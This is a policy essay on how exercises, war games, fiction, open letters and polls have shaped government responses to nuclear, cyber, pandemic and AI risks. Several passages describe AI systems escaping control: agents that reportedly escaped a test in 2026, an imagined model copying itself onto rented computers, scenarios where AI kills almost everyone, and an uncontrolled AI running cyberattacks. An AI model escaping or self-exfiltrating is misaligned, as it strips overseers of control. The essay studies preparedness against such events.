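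Reagan's later decisions don't show whether the Ivy League exercise made him more afraid of nuclear war, because a president can prepare to fight one in order to deter it. On 20 May 1982 he signed a directive to develop a "capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. In September he approved plans to disperse and hide potential successors to the president. The second decision follows directly from what Ivy League and two linked exercises tested, so they may well have influenced it.

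### Proud Prophet and the dispute over its effect

Proud Prophet ran for 12 days in the summer of 1983 and involved several hundred players. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on nuclear strategy, came up with the idea and led the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. The teams used NATO's existing doctrine, a realistic version of the American nuclear war plan, and Soviet plans as American experts understood them.

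*CHINESE NUCLEAR STRATEGY*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, recounts how the game escalated. The Soviet team released a biological agent in Bonn, the West German capital, then invaded and used chemical weapons on NATO airfields. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered small nuclear artillery strikes, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then moved on to larger weapons. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally, Weinberger ordered the all-out strike that NATO doctrine prescribed. About half a billion people died in the first exchanges.

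Paul Bracken, who recorded the game as it was played, later wrote that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected several ideas, including using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. American planners had expected a limited strike to make the Soviet Union stop, but the game suggested that it would do the opposite. Bracken also argued that the game moderated how the administration talked and thought about nuclear war.

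His account of what Weinberger learned is plausible. The defence secretary had given the orders himself, under rules taken from his own side's plans, so he could not easily call the result unfair. The evidence for the wider claim is much weaker. The military has blacked out most of the game's official report, and the National Security Archive notes that nobody knows whether Weinberger ever told Reagan about the game. The doctrine that led to catastrophe in the game also remained NATO policy until after the Cold War, though Weinberger could not have changed it alone.

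Many other things influenced the administration in the same two years. Officials slowly realised that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, especially after a NATO exercise that November. Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, had seen films about nuclear war, and from 1985 had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev. Because all these influences pushed policy in the same direction, nobody can say how much Proud Prophet mattered, if it mattered at all.

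### Eligible Receiver, a test on real systems

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the Pentagon's computer defences without warning most of the people who ran them. In the exercise, called Eligible Receiver, a team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for North Korea. Using tools anyone could obtain, they broke into real military networks within days, including some at the national command centre, but they only simulated attacks on civilian power and emergency telephone systems.

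LeMay could say that SIGMA's umpires had undervalued air power. Pentagon sceptics could likewise dispute the simulated part of this exercise, but not the break-ins, because the team had actually obtained passwords. The exercise also showed that nobody was in charge of defending the networks as a whole, according to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

In December 1998, 18 months after the Eligible Receiver exercise, the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks. Other events may have contributed to the decision, including real intrusions into military computers in the meantime. Still, the task force closely matched a weakness that the exercise had exposed, which makes this one of the stronger cases for an exercise's influence. No equivalent test exists for an intelligence explosion as a whole, but a government could run a surprise test of one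 part of its response, such as how quickly officials could find out who had the power to shut down a data centre.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, four American research organisations ran Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Most of the other players had held senior posts in earlier governments. Over 13 simulated days, the disease spread to 25 states, about 16,000 people fell ill, and the players ran short of vaccine.

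That autumn the government decided to buy enough vaccine for every American. It had ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before Dark Winter, and expanded the order only after terrorists attacked New York and Washington on 11 September. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the following weeks. One of the exercise's designers, Randall Larsen, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on 20 September, but judging by the dates, Dark Winter at most helped officials picture a danger that they had suddenly begun to take seriously.

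The outcome also depended heavily on the designers' assumption that each infected person would pass smallpox to about ten others early in the outbreak. In December 2001 Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that the number was between 3.5 and 6. Without countermeasures, one case would lead to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection at the designers' rate, but between 43 and 216 at the lower rates. The outbreak would still have been a disaster, but the government would have had more time to contain it.

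### Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and lessons left undone

Britain's Exercise Cygnus had much less effect, although more people took part. For three days in October 2016, about 950 people from government departments, the health service and local bodies responded to an imagined influenza pandemic. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, took part. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 detailed lessons.

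The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, found that officials had completed only eight of the 22 by June 2020, several months into the pandemic. One reason was that the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the work did produce draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Nobody had to be persuaded that a pandemic was possible, since influenza was already at the top of the national risk register. The British government expected a pandemic and planned for one but did not finish acting on the plan.

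The Inquiry also concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus began with influenza already widespread, so it tested how services would cope, not how to stop the disease spreading. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Alice, dealt with MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but officials did little about those either. The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report and an action plan. This would let outsiders see which lessons officials had not acted on.

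The American exercise Crimson Contagion is often cited as an equally clear failure, but it left officials much less time to act. From January to August 2019, federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals worked through a simulated influenza outbreak that began in China and threatened to kill 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of protective equipment. The first known Covid-19 cases appeared about two months later, in December, whereas Britain had had more than three years after its exercise. In two months, American officials could have settled who was in charge, but they could hardly have built factories for masks. An exercise about AI could leave even less time if progress were already accelerating.

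### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere began developing in 2017. It is meant to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" about AI, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, in secret if it wishes. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

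Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came mainly from university and training courses, student groups, think tanks and AI companies, and government does not appear among the types of client. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI already. Some patterns kept recurring:

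- Companies raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research.
- Governments reacted to problems after they had appeared. On a ten-point scale of global stability, the world typically fell from seven to two or three by the fourth turn.
- The side that was losing the race often attacked the leader to stop it from deploying advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) notes that the designers' concern about this has grown over time.
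- In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually broke the agreement.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators nearly always offered that choice. Games in which players paused before anyone reached AGI often ended better.

The facilitators believe the game can change players' beliefs in big ways. They report that it made dramatic change from AI seem like something people could discuss in professional settings, and that it left many players less confident in their own plans. These impressions come from conversations during and just after games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published no before-and-after figures, but said a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way.

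Organizers could easily add a basic survey before and after a game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the share of the audience at the Harvard lecture event who strongly agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Organizers could ask the same questions of players and of a second group that reads a report on the same scenario, then survey both groups again six months later. This would show whether playing changes views more than reading does, and whether the effect lasts.

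Three facilitators said the games had changed their own views. They became more worried about war between the leading AI powers, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if Western countries kept their autonomy. They also concluded that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments behave, because both respond to incentives. This is notable because they had built a game to inform decision-makers. It also fits the SIGMA games, whose sceptical players understood the results.

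### AI exercises and serving officials

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project uses exercises partly to write its forecasts, and drew on about 25 of them for "AI 2027". Players take roles such as the US president, the head of a leading company and the AI systems themselves, and the game usually starts when AI is about to take over AI research. It therefore deals directly with an intelligence explosion and can explore what a president might do once research accelerates. But it assumes the step that sceptics dispute, so it can't provide evidence that *r* is above 1.

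RAND, an American research institute that helped develop modern war gaming, began a series of exercises on AGI in 2025. In one, players act as senior national security officials while cyberattacks spread. They must work out whether the attacker is a group of people, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controls. The right response depends on the answer, and governments have no established procedure for the third possibility. The exercise would be useful even if AI progress stayed steady.

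The clearest public example with serving officials is a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The workshop was closer to a scenario discussion than a war game, and participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them.

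Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five paths that AI might take by 2030. In three of them, AI stalls, advances and then levels off, or progresses quickly but falls short of AGI. In the fourth, progress accelerates, possibly because AI has automated AI research. In the fifth, many copies of AGI produce still faster advances and perhaps superintelligence. The last two describe an intelligence explosion without using the term. The workshop's own scenarios ranged from a stall to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must prepare for the whole range, and that AGI or superintelligence might be only one or two years away. One recommendation that participants raised was to prevent anyone from building either until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

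Part of the Canadian government co-hosted the workshop, and in doing so helped to identify an intelligence explosion as a possibility and took a small step towards planning for one. It did not adopt the workshop's conclusions, which do not necessarily reflect the views of all the participants. The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the workshop is not evidence that Canadian officials thought an intelligence explosion was likely.

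In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on a narrower danger, attacks against AI systems, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. As with Eligible Receiver, the participants dealt with a limited problem that an agency already had the authority to address.

### Do designers build in their conclusions?

The main objection to all these exercises is that the designers decide in advance what the players will learn. In Intelligence Rising, the designers made AI progress faster than they themselves expected, partly so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought. They also set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so when the players' governments fell behind, that partly reflected the design. The same people designed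 the game, ran it and analysed the results, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the direction of the stories.

Less obvious rules also affect what players learn. When several teams deploy advanced AI on the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, the game would end well 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two and 34% with three. Whatever players did, they would learn that races are dangerous. The rule may describe the real world correctly, but playing the game can't show that it does.

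One reply is that players keep some freedom. Nobody told the teams in Intelligence Rising to break their agreements, and Weinberger could have refused to order the final strike. Another is that organisers can change the assumptions and check whether the result holds, as it did across SIGMA games with different scenarios, rules and players. This is only partly reassuring, because the same institution ran every game and may have kept the same beliefs about North Vietnam. SIGMA's accuracy is also weaker evidence for war games in general than it looks, because people remember the games that came true.

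Officials can also use the objection to dismiss a result they dislike. Schneider and Ganz argue that people tend to ignore, suppress or discredit games that conflict with what they want. LeMay may have been right that the umpires undervalued air power, but he had spent his career promoting it.

The objection is strong against using a game to predict how fast AI will improve, because the designers choose the speed. It is much weaker when players discover that two departments each expected the other to take charge, since that is true whether or not the imagined crisis is likely. Exercises are therefore more useful for planning for an intelligence explosion than for persuading anyone to expect one. They may still change some players' minds about the speed of AI, but players persuaded by a designer's assumption have learned only what the designer believed.

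### Planning by capability

Another way to reduce the designers' influence is to depend less on any single scenario. In August, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments stop trying to rank AI dangers by likelihood and instead work out which powers and skills they would need across many different crises. Defence planners already use this approach.

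Mengesha and colleagues criticise the usual method with a British example. Influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's preparations did not anticipate a disease that spread widely through people without symptoms. The government's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Either rule could easily exclude an intelligence explosion until it was about to start. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in June 2026, including one called "Take-off", but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it did not work out what the state would have to be able to do in each.

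Their method starts with a varied set of scenarios. For each type of crisis, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, one of the questions is whether recursive self-improvement has happened, so planners must consider crises with and without it. They then list capabilities, each as an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Raters also score how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might cause.

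In an exercise where an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, officials can ask who would notice, which department would be responsible, and what law would let that department order a shutdown. They don't need to agree on how likely such an escape is, which avoids much of the dispute that makes ministers reluctant to act on warnings about AI.

In a small trial, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities. If a full study confirmed this, a government could begin by choosing a lead department for each kind of crisis. This would be cheap and would not require the government to believe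 in an intelligence explosion.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative. They assigned the ratings themselves, and nobody knows how well a government could contain a runaway model because none has tried. The choice of scenarios can still bias the results. In the 2000s, the US government used 15 scenarios to draw up a national list of capabilities, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards attacks. Mengesha and colleagues' questions at least make such choices visible, so critics can propose different ones.

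By design, the method also does not cover when to act. A government that acquired every capability on the list would still have to decide which signs of acceleration would justify using them.

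## Can films, books and public warnings move leaders?

A film, book or open letter can influence policy by prompting a leader to ask questions, or by alarming voters whom the leader then tries to satisfy. Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton each pressed their officials about a danger after encountering it in fiction, and new policy followed, though officials had already been working on both dangers for years. There is less evidence of influence through voters. About 100 million Americans watched a film about nuclear war in 1983 and barely changed their views on arms policy. Polls have shown wide unease about AI since at least 2023, but Congress has not passed a law on superintelligence.

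### WarGames and the first directive on computer security

On 4 June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that four days later Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, Reagan's question led to a series of memos and studies, and then to NSDD-145, a directive on computer security that Reagan signed in September 1984. It was the first White House directive to discuss what people now call cyber warfare.

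A CIA cover sheet on an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates this account. It shows that a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The official who filled in the sheet noted that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope, but did not mention the president or the film.

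Reagan's question may have led the group to add computers. But officials revising a six-year-old policy might have added them anyway. That summer the press was also reporting on the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The question probably sped up existing work and gave it the president's backing. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), continued programmes begun under the 1977 directive.

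When Reagan responded to *WarGames*, the warning behind it was 16 years old. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had written that someone who broke into one part of a network could roam through the rest. When the screenwriters asked him in 1980 whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a line into the computer open so they could work from home.

The directive put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting government computers. Members of Congress did not want a spy agency to have that much power, and in 1987 they passed a law putting another agency in charge of protecting most civilian systems. Kaplan writes that senior officials then lost interest until real intrusions occurred in the 1990s.

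### The Day After

Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He wrote that his administration would "take it over" and say it showed why existing policy had to continue.

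Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did speak more gently about the Soviet Union from January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles. But he had proposed eliminating those missiles in 1981. In his November diary entry, he also described a "most sobering" briefing on the nuclear war plan and a talk about opening new channels to Soviet leaders, whom he thought paranoid about being attacked. He changed nothing in the short term, and new American missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast, as planned.

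About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, making it the most-watched television film ever, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). For *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the night of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war changed little. Support for Reagan unexpectedly rose, as it often does for presidents in a crisis.

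In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households about more than policy, two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more and were more willing to take part in anti-nuclear activities, but they felt less able to make a difference. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the film's publicity affected them, but without a group that had escaped the publicity, they couldn't rule out that other news had caused the changes.

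The film also had little room to change public opinion. Overpeck notes that up to eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by 1982. The Senate still rejected a freeze three weeks before the broadcast.

### Clinton and The Cobra Event

In December 1997 the geneticist Craig Venter urged Clinton to read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Clinton read it and asked officials what they thought of it. John Hamre of the Pentagon called the scenario "theoretically plausible", according to Wright's (2007) history of American bioterrorism policy. Clinton met cabinet members and scientists on 10 April 1998, and the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) lists Venter among them. By October Clinton had signed a budget with about $51 million for a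 civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, TIME reports.

Clinton's government was already working on the problem. In June 1995, after a Japanese cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, he had signed an order giving the highest priority to defence against nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism. In 1996 Congress authorised $42.6 million to prepare for such attacks at home. Clinton later said that both the novel and real attacks had influenced him.

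Officials had also helped Preston with the book. Richard Danzig, a Pentagon official who had tried to interest sceptical colleagues in the threat, helped him gain access inside the government. Frank Young, who had run emergency preparedness in the Public Health Service, advised Preston and later chaired the April 1998 meeting. As with *WarGames*, people who already knew about a danger had put their case into a story that reached a president.

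Vessey could check *WarGames* within a week by asking people who dealt with real networks, but Hamre could not test a virus that did not exist. Officials face the same difficulty with an intelligence explosion. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quotes C. J. Peters, a leading virologist, on Preston's invented virus: "No way in hell it would work". Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, agreed. A stockpile could still be useful against anthrax or smallpox, so Clinton's main decision did not depend on the plot being realistic.

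### Recombinant DNA and nuclear winter

Zinder had signed a famous warning himself. In July 1974 he and ten other American biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee and consider guidelines.

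Researchers appear to have respected the pause, and the NIH formed its committee within months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions suited to the risk. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were binding on anyone who received its funding.

Berg's group had several advantages. Its members and their colleagues ran the experiments, so they could stop them before any government acted. The NIH could enforce rules through its grants, and there was hardly any industry to object. The group was less successful at getting scientists and politicians to agree on a law. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

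The campaign about nuclear winter started with a much larger audience. On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and freeze much of the Earth. In the main scenario that he and four colleagues published in *Science* that December, temperatures far from the coast fell to between −15 and −25°C. They thought even 100 megatons, a small fraction of the superpowers' arsenals, might cause similar cooling if used on cities. Sagan argued for cutting the arsenals below that level. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included heat from the oceans and found much milder cooling.

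The effect of the nuclear winter theory on policy is disputed. Congress made the Pentagon report on it, and in 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible but treated it as another reason for deterrence and missile defence. Reagan spoke about it in an interview that year but did not change his policy. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about it had been a great stimulus to act, but he was looking back after 15 years and had other reasons to cut spending on weapons. The historian Lawrence Badash concluded in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) that the theory had little effect on American policy.

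Berg wanted a delay of some months in his own field, while Sagan wanted two rival governments to give up most of their weapons. That difference may explain their differing results better than the quality of the science does. A worldwide slowdown in AI is closer to Sagan's request.

### The 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that his country would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement and said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European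 Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The statement was probably less decisive than those eight days suggest. In April, Sunak's government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. On 24 May, before the statement came out, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The statement then gave him a respectable source to quote. He also had an ordinary political motive, since he wanted Britain to lead on AI.

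Sunak lost office in July 2024, but the testing body he set up survived as the AI Security Institute, whose directors advised Andy Burnham in November 2026. If the statement helped to create the institute, that may be its most important effect.

### Vance and "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its research. A Chinese rival steals the company's model, and the US government has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it races on and AI kills almost everyone. In the other it slows down long enough to build systems that people can control, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

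In a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read Daniel Kokotajlo's work. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI got out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China might keep going. He understood the danger, but he gave the same reason for continuing that leaders give in the ending of Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario where everyone dies.

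This is good evidence that a story can bring the idea of an intelligence explosion to the White House, but there is no evidence that it changed a decision there. A detailed story can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found with professional forecasters. Readers may therefore remember 2027 as a prediction and lose trust in the writers if no intelligence explosion happens that year.

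### Pacing the Frontier

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

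The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they disagreed about what should happen next. The cautious wording allowed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to sign the same text.

The signatories, like Berg's group, did the work they were warning about, but they did not stop first as the biologists had, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. Axios also reports that OpenAI helped to shape the statement and that Sam Altman had raised the idea of slowing down with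 White House officials, so the statement was only partly a protest by employees against their bosses.

One bill, George Whitesides's proposal to monitor self-improving AI, can be linked to the statement because his office presented it as a response. But the statement came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the disclosure. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws also called for coordinated pacing that September and described the escaped agents' behaviour as a "warning shot".

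### The September warnings and the attack on "doomerism"

Researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in early September. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Two colleagues still at the company supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks said that developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought less responsible rivals would build AI anyway.

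The warnings were more credible because researchers rarely speak against their employer's commercial interest. The researchers also gave odds and a rough date, which most politicians avoid doing. Coxon gave Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar new evidence to cite for their bill to ban superintelligence, which they had announced the week before.

The University of Cambridge's programme on AI science and policy published Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion on 28 September, and the press concentrated on who had written it. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, led with Geoffrey Hinton and the researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, who wrote in a personal capacity. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote near the top that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and explained only further down that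 Chan and colleagues thought it far from certain. An official who read only the first paragraphs would have wrongly concluded that they had forecast one.

By then Trump had called the danger a hoax, and his allies were attacking the people behind the warnings. For *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House that month. The adviser wrote that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charity, had built an "AI-doom pipeline". He accused the movement of caring more for shrimp than for families, and placed Amodei at its foundation. Anthropic had been distancing itself from the movement.

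As Curi and Caputo describe it, the memo covers the beliefs and friendships of the people giving the warnings. It doesn't address the returns to AI research or whether AI can automate its own development. But readers who lack the time to judge a technical claim often judge the person making it. The critics were not all on Trump's side. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's claims about AI safety were also wrong.

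### Have the warnings divided the parties?

In early polls, concern about AI was higher on the right than on the left, contrary to what Trump's attacks might suggest. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, shortly before the CAIS statement, found that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity. By June 2025 Pew's figures for the two parties were almost equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. So two years of warnings about extinction had not turned concern about AI into a Democratic cause. These questions cover AI in general, though, so people may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos rather than superintelligence.

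Trump's "hoax" posts could change that. Finding out would require polls that asked Republicans and Democrats the same question before and after September 2026, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The evidence from politicians' behaviour is mixed. Trump and his allies have attacked the warnings, but Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Jim Banks have kept asking for oversight, and Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern.

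Opinion on climate change shows how quickly a partisan gap can open. In the late 1990s, just under half of Democrats and just under half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The science had become stronger over that period, while party leaders had moved apart on the issue. When Trump compared people worried about AI with people worried about the climate, he was inviting his voters to treat the two subjects alike.

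### Polls and message experiments on superintelligence

Pollsters find more or less support for restricting AI depending on what they ask. Besides Pew and Reuters/Ipsos, Gallup has asked about safety rules. YouGov asked about a ban in a poll for ControlAI, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, ran its own survey.

| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
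|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% yes |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or the fastest possible development | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% concerned, 10% excited |
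| FLI, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | What should happen with superhuman AI | 64% wait for proof of safety or never build it, 5% support the status quo |

Only YouGov and FLI asked about superintelligence, and both did so for campaigners. FLI's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. FLI published the result around the same time as a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Over 50,000 people signed the call, including well-known figures from the left and right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The cause can therefore attract both sides, but people who choose to sign are not a representative sample of the public.

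All five polls also predate the escapes and warnings of 2026. The earlier warnings do not seem to have steadily increased fear. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In mid-2025 the figure was 43%.

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether a warning changed anyone's mind. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counters the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. But Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes soon after people had read a few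 headlines, and did not test arguments about an intelligence explosion or track how people later voted.

### From public concern to votes and laws

Most people who tell pollsters they want AI to slow down will vote on other issues. In a study of 39 policies across the American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) found that policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Policy followed opinion more closely on issues that got a lot of public attention. A widespread but shallow worry may therefore have little effect until an event makes it prominent or a politician campaigns on it.

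California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, shows how easily the framing of a poll can sway public opinion. A poll for one of the bill's sponsors found 77% support. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support after telling respondents that the bill would create a new agency and might cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. Legislators passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of companies. Public support may have helped to keep the subject under discussion, but Newsom had also commissioned a group of experts to advise him, and companies found the second bill easier to accept.

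The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first after the summer's incidents. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack Silicon Valley "titans" who dig bunkers for themselves while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He evidently thought his supporters would like this. It is much harder to tell whether the issue won him any votes, because Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, and voters angry about data centres or electricity bills could have cheered the same line.

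## Do demonstrations and accidents persuade where arguments fail?

Years of argument about AI safety had little effect on the Trump administration. But in April 2026 Anthropic demonstrated how well its Mythos model could hack, and within weeks this led officials who had dismissed warnings about AI to discuss reviewing models before release. They had mainly learned that AI could help hackers, and they said little in public about AI that improves itself.

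### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public. Officials therefore have no time to prepare their response, and people who have asked for change for years may suddenly get a hearing. An earthquake or an oil spill fits well. The start of an intelligence explosion might not, because it could be gradual, do no immediate harm and happen inside a company.

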